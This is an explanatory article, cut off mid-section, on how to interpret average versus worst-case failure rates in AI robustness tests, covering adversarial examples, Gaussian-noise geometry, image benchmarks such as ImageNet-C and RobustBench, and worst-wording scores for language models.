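# How to interpret a low average failure rate when small input changes cause failures

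## What does a failure rate in a robustness test measure?

A robustness test measures whether an AI system keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs change in ways that should make no difference. A program that labels photographs should still answer "dog" when the picture is slightly darker, and a language model should still get a sum right when the question contains a typo. Testers usually report the result as a single percentage, called the failure rate. That term can refer to several different quantities, which can be as far apart as 1% and 100% for the same system.

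A robustness test needs a system, a collection of test inputs, a failure criterion, a perturbation set and a rule for choosing perturbations. The failure criterion defines in advance which outputs count as failures. For a classifier, this is normally any label other than the correct one. A perturbation is a small change to an input that should not change the correct response. An input's perturbation set contains the original input and all versions of it whose changes count as small in the test. Testers can rarely try them all, so they either sample some at random or search for one that makes the system fail. A search is adaptive when it uses knowledge of the system, or the system's earlier responses, to choose the next input.

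The same method works for data other than images and text. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) add drift, noise or gaps to the sensor readings that a forecasting model receives. Since a broken sensor on a wind turbine does not change the wind, they score the forecast against the original target.

Random testing and searching for failures come from different fields. Searching for failures, or adversarial testing, began in security. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history, traces it to 2004 and to attacks on spam filters, not to 2014, as is commonly believed. The modern wave of work followed *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that a change a person could hardly perceive made a neural network mislabel an image. Szegedy and colleagues found the change by maximizing the network's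 prediction error. Random testing has roots in speech recognition, where street noise and background chatter are everyday problems and researchers had published noisy test recordings by 2000. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) recounts that history and applies the approach to photographs. Its ImageNet-C benchmark uses 15 types of corruption, such as blur, snow and camera noise, at five levels of severity each.

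### The error set and the rates

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes both kinds of test in terms of an error set, E, which contains every possible input on which the system fails. Random testing estimates the fraction of perturbed inputs that fall inside E, while adversarial testing searches for any point in E that is close to the original input.

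Write x₁, …, xₙ for the test inputs, S(x) for the perturbation set of x, and x′ for a member of S(x). The per-input failure probability is the chance that a randomly drawn perturbation of one input produces a failure:

p(x) = Pr[x′ ∈ E], with x′ drawn at random from S(x).

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define the complement, 1 − p(x), and call it probabilistic robustness. The average failure rate is the mean of these probabilities over the test inputs:

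r = (p(x₁) + … + p(xₙ)) / n.

If the test uses no perturbations, S(x) contains only x, and r is the ordinary error rate on the original inputs. A report has to specify which version it gives, since both are called "average", and how the tester drew the perturbations. For one classifier of tissue images, Zhang and colleagues' figures imply an average failure rate of about 60% under motion blur and 23% under changes in colour saturation.

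The worst-case failure rate ignores how often an input fails and counts only whether it can:

W = the share of x₁, …, xₙ for which at least one x′ in S(xᵢ) lies in E.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, write the same quantity as Pr[∃x′ ∈ Ball(x): h(x′) ≠ c(x′)], where x is a randomly drawn input. Ball(x) is the set of inputs within a fixed distance of x, h(x′) is the system's answer for x′, and c(x′) is the correct answer. Many papers instead report 1 − W, which they call robust accuracy.

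Almost nobody knows W in practice. Ford and colleagues could not feasibly compute the exact distance from an image to its nearest error, so they ran a search and reported the nearest error they found. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar procedure as the usual one, in which a search with a limited number of steps replaces a check of all the neighbours. The found worst-case rate, F, is the share of test inputs for which the search found a failure. F can never exceed W, but it can be lower because a weak search can miss failures that exist. F therefore depends on the search as well as the system. For example, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a 40-step search leaves accuracy about 1% higher than a standard suite of four attacks does on the same classifier.

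Language models and agents (systems that use a model to plan and to operate software tools) may succeed on an input in one run and fail on the same input in the next. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) points out that sampling and tool failures make agents' results hard to reproduce. For such systems, p(x) has to cover randomness in the output as well as in the perturbation, and the error set no longer has a sharp boundary.

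### One average, two different systems

Suppose a test uses 1,000 inputs and runs 100 versions of each, the original and 99 perturbed versions, for a total of 100,000 trials. If the system fails 1,000 of them, its average failure rate is 1%.

In case A, ten inputs fail on all 100 perturbations and the other 990 never fail. In case B, every input fails on exactly one perturbation, which is never the original input.

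| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate over all trials | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate on the originals alone | 1% | 0% |
| Per-input failure probability | 1 for ten inputs, 0 for the rest | 0.01 for every input |
| Worst-case failure rate | 1% | 100% |
| Nearby failures | 0 | 1,000 |

A nearby failure is a failing input in the perturbation set of an input that the system handles correctly. Case A has none, because the system already fails on its ten bad inputs before they are perturbed. In case B, the system handles every original input correctly but fails on at least one perturbation of each, so a tester who tried only the originals would report a perfect score.

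A test that draws one random perturbation per input can't distinguish the two cases either, because case A yields ten failures and case B yields about ten. To tell them apart, the tester has to try many versions of each input and record which failures came from the same input. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models. It marks each answer right or wrong in a table of questions by perturbations, then splits the variance of the marks into a part between questions and a part between versions of the same question. In the example, the total variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 in both cases, but all of it lies between inputs in case A and within inputs in case B. For real models, *Brittlebench* estimates that the within-question part is up to half of the total. It treats this estimate as an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations, because each prompt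 was run only once and some of the variation may come from the model's own randomness.

Cases A and B are the two ends of a general bound. Let a test run n inputs through K perturbations each, with average failure rate r, so that it records rnK failures. Let m be the number of inputs with at least one failure. Each of those m inputs accounts for at least one failure and at most K, hence

m ≤ rnK ≤ mK.

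Divide by n and write W for m/n. The left half becomes W ≤ Kr and the right half becomes r ≤ W. Since no share can exceed 1,

r ≤ W ≤ min(1, Kr).

If the average failure rate r is 1% across K = 100 perturbations, the worst-case rate over those perturbations can be anything from 1% to 100%. If r is 0.01% with the same K, the worst-case rate cannot exceed 1%.

Real perturbation sets are much larger than 100. Each small colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of 3,072 numbers. If every number may move up to eight steps in either direction, one image has up to 17³⁰⁷² versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. For the full set, the upper limit on the worst-case rate is therefore 1 at any average failure rate that a test could realistically measure. The worst-case rate over the K versions tried is only a found worst-case rate for the whole set. Real classifiers spread out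 across the range that the bound allows. By 2024, according to Bartoldson and colleagues, the best ones were right on nearly all the original CIFAR-10 images, but on only 74% after a search for changes that cause failures. Ford and colleagues give geometrical reasons to expect something closer to case B than to case A.

Another rate looks like the worst-case failure rate but can be far lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness as the minimum, over all small perturbations δ, of the probability that f(x + δ) = y, where f gives the system's label and y is the correct one. Because the minimum is outside the probability, the formula taken literally picks one δ and applies it to every input. In the worked example, this means finding the column with the most failures in a table with inputs as rows and perturbations as columns. In case B, the column of originals has no failures.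 If the 1,000 failures are spread as evenly as possible over the other 99 columns, the worst column has eleven, a failure rate of 1.1%, even though every row contains a failure.

Published "worst perturbation" figures often give the average effect of the single most damaging change. Romanou and colleagues report that the most damaging word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.49 percentage points across six benchmarks. Readers can't work out from that average how many questions would fail under at least one of the changes.

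### What counts as small

For images, S(x) is usually defined by a limit on how much any colour value may change. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the common limit of 8/255 lets each value shift by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. S(x) then contains every x + δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. A larger limit gives a larger perturbation set, so it can raise W but never lower it, and a worst-case rate can't be interpreted without its limit. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for reporting a curve of the share of inputs that stay correct as the limit grows, rather than the share at one limit. Corruption tests mostly don't use such a limit. Fog, for example, can change almost every pixel a lot and still leave a dog easy to recognise.

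There is no standard measure of how small a change to a text is. Romanou and colleagues include typos, split words, stray spaces, padding with quotation marks, added context such as a persona, and rewording among small changes. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) is stricter and allows only synonyms and grammatical rearrangements that leave a sentence true in exactly the same circumstances. Even two studies of "typos" may measure different things, because research groups tend to write their own code to generate them. *perturber* (2026) gives this as the reason why results from different studies are not directly comparable, and offers a shared catalogue of 68 text perturbations in 11 families.

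### Why the correct answer must stay the same

All these rates assume that the perturbation does not change the correct answer. Diochnos and colleagues call this assumption "truth proximity" and show why it matters by distinguishing three failure criteria. A tester can compare the new output with the system's output on the original input, with the correct answer for the original, or with the correct answer for the changed input. The three criteria agree when the system was right on the original input and the correct answer has not changed. Otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose the ten bad inputs of case A receive the same wrong label on all 100 versions. The output never changes, so a tester who compares it with the original output records no failures, while one who compares it with the correct answer records 1,000.

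If a change to the input also changes the correct answer, the test counts a correct response as a failure. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of altered texts, includes a case in which an automated method replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". A classifier that changes its answer from negative to positive is right, but it is marked wrong because the test still uses the old label.

How often a perturbation changes a text's meaning depends heavily on where the perturbation comes from. For *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues required that perturbations preserve the expected answer and all necessary information. They had a language model judge samples of every type and experts label the riskiest types, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) examined 210 naturally occurring edits that had turned a correct answer into a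 wrong one, and annotators found 86% of them valid. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) started from texts generated by attack programs and kept an example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on a label and the majority label matched the original. This filtering removed around 90% of the examples for most attack methods. The studies used different standards, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a search for failures can easily find edits that change the meaning, so a worst-case failure rate found by searching over text edits deserves little trust until people have read the failures.

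Image tests can also count a wrong answer as a success, when a small change alters what the image shows and the classifier keeps its old answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits within accepted limits so that human labellers saw a different digit. With a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, their automated method succeeded on 21% of images. With a limit of 0.4, changes made by hand succeeded on 88%. One classifier came with a mathematical guarantee that 87% of its test answers would hold under any change up to 0.4. On the hand-made images it agreed with people 12% of the time, because it kept giving the old label to what had become a different digit, so its low worst-case failure rate partly reflected wrong answers.

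A better distance measure can't easily fix this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a measure that never confuses a small change with a change of class is as hard as solving the classification task itself. The problem is smaller at the customary limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate, from a small human study, that about 10% of the images a search generates to fool their best classifier no longer fit their original label. People scored around 90% on all the generated images, so a system with a worst-case failure rate of 10% under that test might already do as well as a person.

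## How can failures be rare and still lie close to most inputs?

Case B, in which every input has one failing version among a hundred, is roughly what we should expect from geometry when an input consists of thousands of numbers. A random change to such an input is spread over thousands of directions, so it moves the input only a little in each. A search can instead put the whole change into the one direction that leads to a failure. A region of failures can therefore lie very near an input even though random changes hardly ever land in it.

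Ford and colleagues work this out for Gaussian noise, which adds to each input value an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

### The linear case

Suppose a linear classifier correctly labels an image x₀ made up of n numbers. The classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers and compares it with a threshold. The inputs whose weighted sum equals the threshold form a flat boundary, and the error set E is the half-space on the far side of it from x₀. Let d be the perpendicular distance from x₀ to the boundary, which is also the distance from x₀ to its nearest error.

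A noisy copy of x₀ fails only if the noise carries it further than d towards the boundary. Movement in the other n − 1 directions runs parallel to the boundary and makes no difference. Since Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, the part that matters is a single bell-curve variable with standard deviation σ, however large n is. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and μ for the failure rate in noise, which is the per-input failure probability of x₀. Then

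μ = Φ(−d/σ), and so d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever μ is below one half, so d comes out positive.

The length of the noise does grow with n. Its squared length is a sum of n squares that average σ² each, so a typical noisy copy lies about σ√n from x₀.

Ford and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ, or about 0.23, away. In three dimensions, typical noise would move an input only about 0.17. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so typical noise moves it 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. A tester who samples noise sees 99 correct answers out of 100 at a distance of 5.54 and might easily conclude that a change of 0.23 is harmless.

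Making failures rarer doesn't help much. The same formula, still with σ = 0.1, gives:

| Failure rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the failure rate μ from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million only about doubles the distance d to the nearest error. The tail of the bell curve shrinks roughly as exp(−d²/2σ²), so the distance grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of 1/μ. For the nearest error to be as far away as noise typically moves the input, the failure rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10⁶⁶⁹.

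A given failure rate is more impressive under stronger noise, but Ford and colleagues report that even at σ = 0.6, the rate has to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5.0 away. Real classifiers fail far more often. One that they trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 failed on 22.5% of new images with the same noise.

These are straight-line distances, while the customary limit of 8/255 applies to each colour value separately. How the two compare depends on the classifier's weights. If all 3,072 values count equally, changing each by 0.23/√3,072 ≈ 0.004 is enough to cross the boundary. That is about one step on the scale from 0 to 255, well within the limit of eight. If the classifier uses only one value, that value has to change by 0.23, or 59 steps, which exceeds the limit.

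### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

Neural networks are not linear, and their error sets can have any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, applies to all of them. An isoperimetric problem is to find the shape of a given size with the smallest border. In the plane, for instance, a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. Under a Gaussian distribution, the size of a set is its probability. Of all sets with probability μ, a half-space has the least probability in its immediate surroundings.

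In symbols, let x be a random noisy copy of x₀ and let E be any set that contains a share μ of such copies. For every distance ε,

Pr[x lies within ε of E] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

The right-hand side equals one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within that distance of an error. In other words, for μ below one half,

median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

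with equality when E is a half-space. In the example with σ = 0.1, any classifier that fails on 1% of the noisy copies has an error within 0.23 of at least half of them, and within 0.47 of at least 99% of them. No choice of architecture or training method can change that except by lowering μ. (Randomized smoothing uses a similar formula for a different purpose, to guarantee that a region contains no failures.)

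The bound is the same expression as in the linear case, but here it limits the distance from *noisy* images to their nearest error and implies nothing about the distance from the clean image. Suppose a classifier is right on everything within 5.71 of the clean image x₀ and wrong on everything beyond. In 3,072 dimensions, with σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies land beyond 5.71. A typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from x₀, so it is only about 0.17 from an error, while the clean image is 5.71 from one. This classifier satisfies the bound. Experiments are needed to determine whether real classifiers leave such a safe zone around clean images.

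### Experiments on photographs

Ford and colleagues tested five image classifiers. Three were for CIFAR-10: one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy images, and one with adversarial training (on images that a search has altered to cause failures). The other two were for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. One of these had ordinary training and the other was trained on noisy images. For each test image, the researchers found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies failed, then searched for the error nearest to the clean image. If the error set were a half-space, that error would be 2.33σ from the clean image.

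Most images were close to this prediction, so real classifiers mostly don't have a large safe zone around clean images. The adversarially trained classifier deviated the most, with errors further away than the linear formula predicts. Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the amount of noise the classifier could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error, but training on noise had more effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had more effect on distance. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so it did not measure larger distances.

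The prediction can be rough for a single image. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", and the noise typically moved the image a distance of about 31. The half-space formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The formula gives the right order of magnitude for most images, but errors can be closer than it predicts.

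To check the isoperimetric inequality, Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, searched for the error nearest to each copy, and took the median distance. All five classifiers were close to the limit the inequality sets. Adversarial training had increased the CIFAR-10 classifier's distances mainly by making it fail less often in noise, which is the only way left to increase them once a classifier is near the limit.

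The failures were also spread over many images, as in case B. For a classifier trained and tested on noise with σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000.

One clear exception is an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST). It withstood small changes well but was right on only 78.2% of images with noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. It seems to have learned to compare each pixel with a threshold, which removes small changes and gives the error set a shape very different from a half-space. The same paper suggests that testers use noise to check claims of robustness, and several published defences that other researchers had already discredited did show no improvement in noise. But the robust digit classifier would fail this check too, so a poor result in noise is only a reason for suspicion.

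### Two spheres

The argument from the isoperimetric inequality starts with noisy copies of one image. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues wanted a similar result for ordinary test inputs, so they invented a task whose geometry they knew exactly. Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, which share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

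In "Adversarial Spheres", a neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors near random points on the inner sphere, moving only along that sphere so that the correct answer could not change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart. A network can therefore classify 20 million random inputs correctly and still fail close to a typical input.

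Their theorem shows why. Let p be the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, at least one half, so that the error set E covers a share 1 − p of the surface. Let d(E) be the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error. Then

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n),

where O hides a constant factor. The proof has two steps:

1. Among all error sets of a given area, the one that keeps the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. This is the sphere's version of the isoperimetric inequality.
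2. In high dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere behaves like a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1/√n. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever way one draws it. A cap that holds 1% of the surface has to begin about 2.33/√n from the equator, which is only 0.10 when n = 500, so it lies close to most of the sphere.

At a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, the same approximation gives a limit of about 0.23, so errors at 0.18 are unsurprising. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found average distances close to the limit whenever they could measure the failure rate.

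One of the designs is simple enough to show how a classifier can be almost perfect and still have errors close to most inputs. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, given by α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside that range, but the estimated failure rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. A random point is spread across all the coordinates, so the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. They don't cancel at a point that lies mostly along directions whose coefficients are all too high or all too low, and a search can find such points.

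The same network trained on 50 million points got every coefficient right and had no errors. The theorem therefore guarantees nearby failures only when the failure rate is above zero. But when Gilmer and colleagues started the network with correct coefficients and kept training it, the average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) continued to fall while the worst-case loss rose. After 1,000 steps, a search could find errors again.

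### Do the theorems apply to real images?

Real photographs don't lie evenly on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a similar limit on MNIST digits and found that any such limit would have to be loose. They constructed an error set, a half-space, that contains 1% of the digits and lies an average of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary network with a failure rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to an error was 1.3. Unlike points spread evenly over a sphere, digits vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, so an error set placed far out along a direction of great variation can stay away from nearly all of them.

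Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. Write r for a classifier's failure rate on the original inputs, W for its worst-case failure rate when changes may be up to size ε, and h(r, ε) for the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of any set with probability r. Then for every classifier

W ≥ h(r, ε).

*Concentration of measure* means that h is close to 1 even for small r and ε. If images had this property, a low average failure rate would unavoidably come with a worst-case rate near 100%. Nobody can check every possible error set, so the researchers searched for sets that contain a given share of the images and grow as little as possible when extended by ε. The share of images that each extended set covers is an upper bound on h.

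On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier failed on 12.7% of the original images, and a search for failures within 8/255 of each image raised the rate to 53%. Mahloujifar and colleagues found an error set that covers 14.2% of the images and grows to only 29.2% when it includes every image within the same distance. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, the worst-case rates were closer, at 10.7% for the classifier and 8.3% for their error set, which suggested that the digit classifier was near the best possible.

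Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, overturned that suggestion by searching among half-spaces and finding sets that grow much less. One covers 5.2% of CIFAR-10 images and grows to 6.3%, whereas the best set from the earlier method grew from 5.9% to 18.1%. On MNIST, a set of 1.25% grows to 1.75%. The shape of the CIFAR-10 data therefore allows a classifier to fail on about 5% of images and have a worst-case failure rate of just over 6%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of the failures of existing classifiers on these collections.

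This does not contradict Ford and colleagues, because their inequality concerns noisy copies of an image, which follow a Gaussian distribution by construction, whatever photographs look like. We can infer a good deal about how close the nearest errors are from a 1% failure rate on noisy copies, but very little from a 1% failure rate on the original images.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the measurements leave out what the images show. A classifier with one of these error sets must be correct on every other input, and there may be no learning method that can produce such a classifier. In a simple model with two Gaussian clusters, they prove that the best error set lies far from the border between the clusters, where even a crude method would get every answer right. Real classifiers tend to fail on images that people also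 disagree about. Zhang and Evans considered only error sets about as ambiguous as those of real classifiers, using a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by many people to measure the disagreement. The estimated ceiling on robustness then fell well below the earlier ones. Ambiguous images may explain part of the gap, though the size of that part depends on how much ambiguity one requires of the error sets.

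Other theorems don't need a failure rate above zero. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review a result of Shafahi and co-authors about inputs whose values all lie between 0 and 1. If a classifier assigns a class less than half of that space, then a share of at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

of the inputs in the class are either misclassified or within distance ε of an input with a different label. U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. If U stays moderate, the share soon approaches 1 as ε grows, even for a classifier that is right on every original image.

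The result has no force if the images of a class crowd into a tiny part of the space, because U is then enormous. Such crowding is also necessary for robustness. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts a large share of its probability into a small volume. (The paper calls such a class "concentrated", which is confusing, since concentration of measure refers to something else and counts against robustness.)

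Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked which situation real images are in. They shrank photographs to a range of sizes, which changed the number of dimensions but not the subject. As resolution rose, the volume that each class occupied shrank exponentially, which is the situation in which the bound with U becomes empty. Failures became easier to find as resolution rose for every kind of network they tried, including ones trained for robustness, although judging by class volume alone, robustness could have become easier. The number of dimensions evidently matters, but the known theorems don't explain why it matters for real images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the way geometry and data combine or the way neural networks are built.

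### What the theorems leave open for text

The smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a character or a word, whereas the colour values in an image can all shift by a tiny amount. Gaussian noise and half-spaces therefore have no obvious counterpart for text. A language model converts words into lists of numbers, and one could add noise to those, but most of the resulting points don't correspond to any text a user could type.

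Concentration of measure does exist for sequences of symbols. Suppose a text consists of n words drawn independently of one another, and a model fails on a share μ of such texts. A standard inequality (McDiarmid's) then implies that the average number of words one has to replace to reach a failure is at most

√(n·ln(1/μ)/2).

For a text of 1,000 words and a failure rate of 1%, the limit is 48 words. For a failure rate of 1 in a million, it is 83 words, so the distance again grows slowly as failures become rarer. For a text of 100 words and a failure rate of 1%, the limit is 15 words.

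We can infer little about real language from these numbers, because the formula lets any word replace any other, while words in a sentence depend heavily on one another. Fifteen arbitrary word replacements in a 100-word paragraph would usually change its meaning, and with it the correct answer. The earlier bound W ≤ min(1, Kr) still applies to a test with K harmless rewordings of each input, but it is only an upper bound, and the theorems here give no useful lower bound. We would have to test actual models to find out how many inputs have failures nearby.

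## How far apart are average and worst-case results in practice?

For an ordinary image classifier, the average and worst-case failure rates can differ by almost 100 percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a network with standard training that mislabels about 5% of the original CIFAR-10 images. When a search for harmful changes can alter each colour value by up to 8/255, the network mislabels all of them. Language models and agents also do much worse on the worst wording of a prompt than on average, but researchers measure this in ways that are harder to compare.

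### How the image benchmarks produce their numbers

ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich, contains 75 damaged versions of each of 50,000 photographs, one for each corruption and level of severity. The classifier labels all 3.75 million images. For each corruption, the tester adds up the classifier's error rates at the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

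CE = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + … + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are the classifier's error rates and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean of the 15 ratios, multiplied by 100, is the *mean corruption error*. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the result, but it also makes the score easy to misread. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scores about 77. This means that it makes about 77% as many errors as AlexNet, which fails on about 79% of the corrupted images. ResNet-50 therefore fails on about 61% of them.

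The score is an average, but since every photograph has 75 versions, a tester could also get a worst-case figure by counting the photographs with at least one failure. The average doesn't determine this count. By the bound W ≤ min(1, Kr) with K = 75, every photograph could have a failing version once the average failure rate reaches 1/75, or about 1.3%.

RobustBench ranks classifiers by robust accuracy. It runs AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four search methods, on each test image. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels the original correctly and no method finds a change within the size limit that causes a failure. One minus the robust accuracy is therefore the worst-case failure rate that the search found.

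RobustBench also ranks classifiers on random corruptions, and a few models appear in both rankings. The table shows their error rates, rounded to whole percentages. The search limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Classifier | Original images | Corrupted images | After a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5% | 27% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8% | 17% | 33% |
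| ImageNet, ordinary training | 23% | 61% | 100% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 31% | 64% | 62% |

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that Rebuffi and colleagues published in 2021 handles most images correctly even after a search for nearby failures. The search finds such failures for about a quarter of the test images, compared with about 95% for the ordinary classifier. The 2024 classifiers of Bartoldson and colleagues lowered the worst-case failure rate found by search to about 26%.

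A model's average result is a poor guide to its worst-case result. The two ImageNet classifiers differ by only three percentage points in error on corrupted images, and the one with the higher error does far better when tested with a search for input changes that cause failures.

In the last row, the average error on corrupted images is slightly higher than the worst-case error that the search found. This is possible because the two errors cover different sets of perturbations. An average can't exceed the worst case over the same set. Corruptions such as fog aren't restricted to the limit of 4/255, so most corrupted images lie outside the set that the search explores. The difference between a corruption score and a robust accuracy therefore reflects both how the tester chooses perturbations and how large they may be. Comparing the first and last columns is safer because the original image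 belongs to the searched set.

### Testing against several kinds of change

A classifier's robust accuracy also depends on the kind of change allowed. In RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking, every colour value may change slightly. A tester can instead limit the straight-line distance from the original (the ℓ₂ norm) or the total size of the changes (the ℓ₁ norm), which allows large changes to a few values.

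*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested ten CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench against several kinds of input change. Compared with their accuracy when only the change to each value was limited, their accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower on average across the kinds of change and 23.5 points lower under the most damaging kind.

These figures have several problems. The difference between the average and the worst kind is 23.5 − 12.3 = 11.2 points, as the results section states, but the abstract gives it as 23.5. The preprint also gives 23.5 as both the mean drop for all ten classifiers and the drop for a single one. For each kind of change, the set-up lists several limits, the largest of which lets every colour value move by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Talluri doesn't say which limits produced the headline figures, so readers can't tell whether these classifiers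 are especially weak against ℓ₁ changes or whether the ℓ₁ limit was looser.

Talluri also uses "worst" in a narrow sense, to mean a classifier's lowest accuracy under any one kind of change. Suppose a classifier is right on 60%, 55% and 45% of images under three kinds of change. Its worst result is 45%. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the classifier is right on 45% of images under all three kinds. But the failure rates of 40%, 45% and 55% add up to more than 100%, so every image could fail under at least one kind of change. The worst result is 45% in both cases.

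Robustness to one kind of change plausibly carries over poorly to others. According to Talluri, an earlier benchmark, MultiRobustBench, tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each, and the models' worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. But the 23.5-point figure is weak evidence of the effect's size, and it shouldn't be quoted as a gap between average and worst-case results.

### Rewording questions for language models

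For language models, the closest counterpart to a worst-case image test is to ask the same question in several ways and keep the worst answer. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) did this with realistic user requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and revised them to preserve the meaning and keep the language fluent. Seven models then answered each original request and its ten paraphrases.

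Most of these requests have no single correct answer, so the score is a preference and not a failure rate. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own and estimated the chance that the tested model's answer was better. A score of 50 means that the two are equally good. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Original wording | Mean of 11 wordings | Worst of 11 | Best of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
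| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.46 | 19.96 | 5.44 | 39.88 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.61 | 19.52 | 5.42 | 43.54 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.48 | 23.97 | 4.83 | 52.05 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.23 | 29.18 | 9.38 | 54.86 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.57 | 31.04 | 8.73 | 62.38 |

Llama-2-70B-chat was slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo with the best wording of each request but almost always lost to it with the worst. Cao and colleagues picked the worst wording separately for each request and then averaged the results, so their worst-wording figure is calculated like a worst-case failure rate, unlike Talluri's.

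Larger models were better on average, but the gap between best and worst remained. It was 38 points for the 7B version of Llama 2, 47 for the 13B version and 45 for the 70B version.

A developer also couldn't fix the problem by telling users which wordings to avoid. The three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and across all seven models the share was close to zero. Cao and colleagues also tried to predict a model's worst wording from how predictable the text was to the model and from the model's internal activations, but neither worked well.

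These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, as is the question of what a "worst of 11" score means.

### Why the worst score falls as wordings are added

Let s₁, …, s_K be a model's scores on K wordings of one request. Adding another wording can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged:

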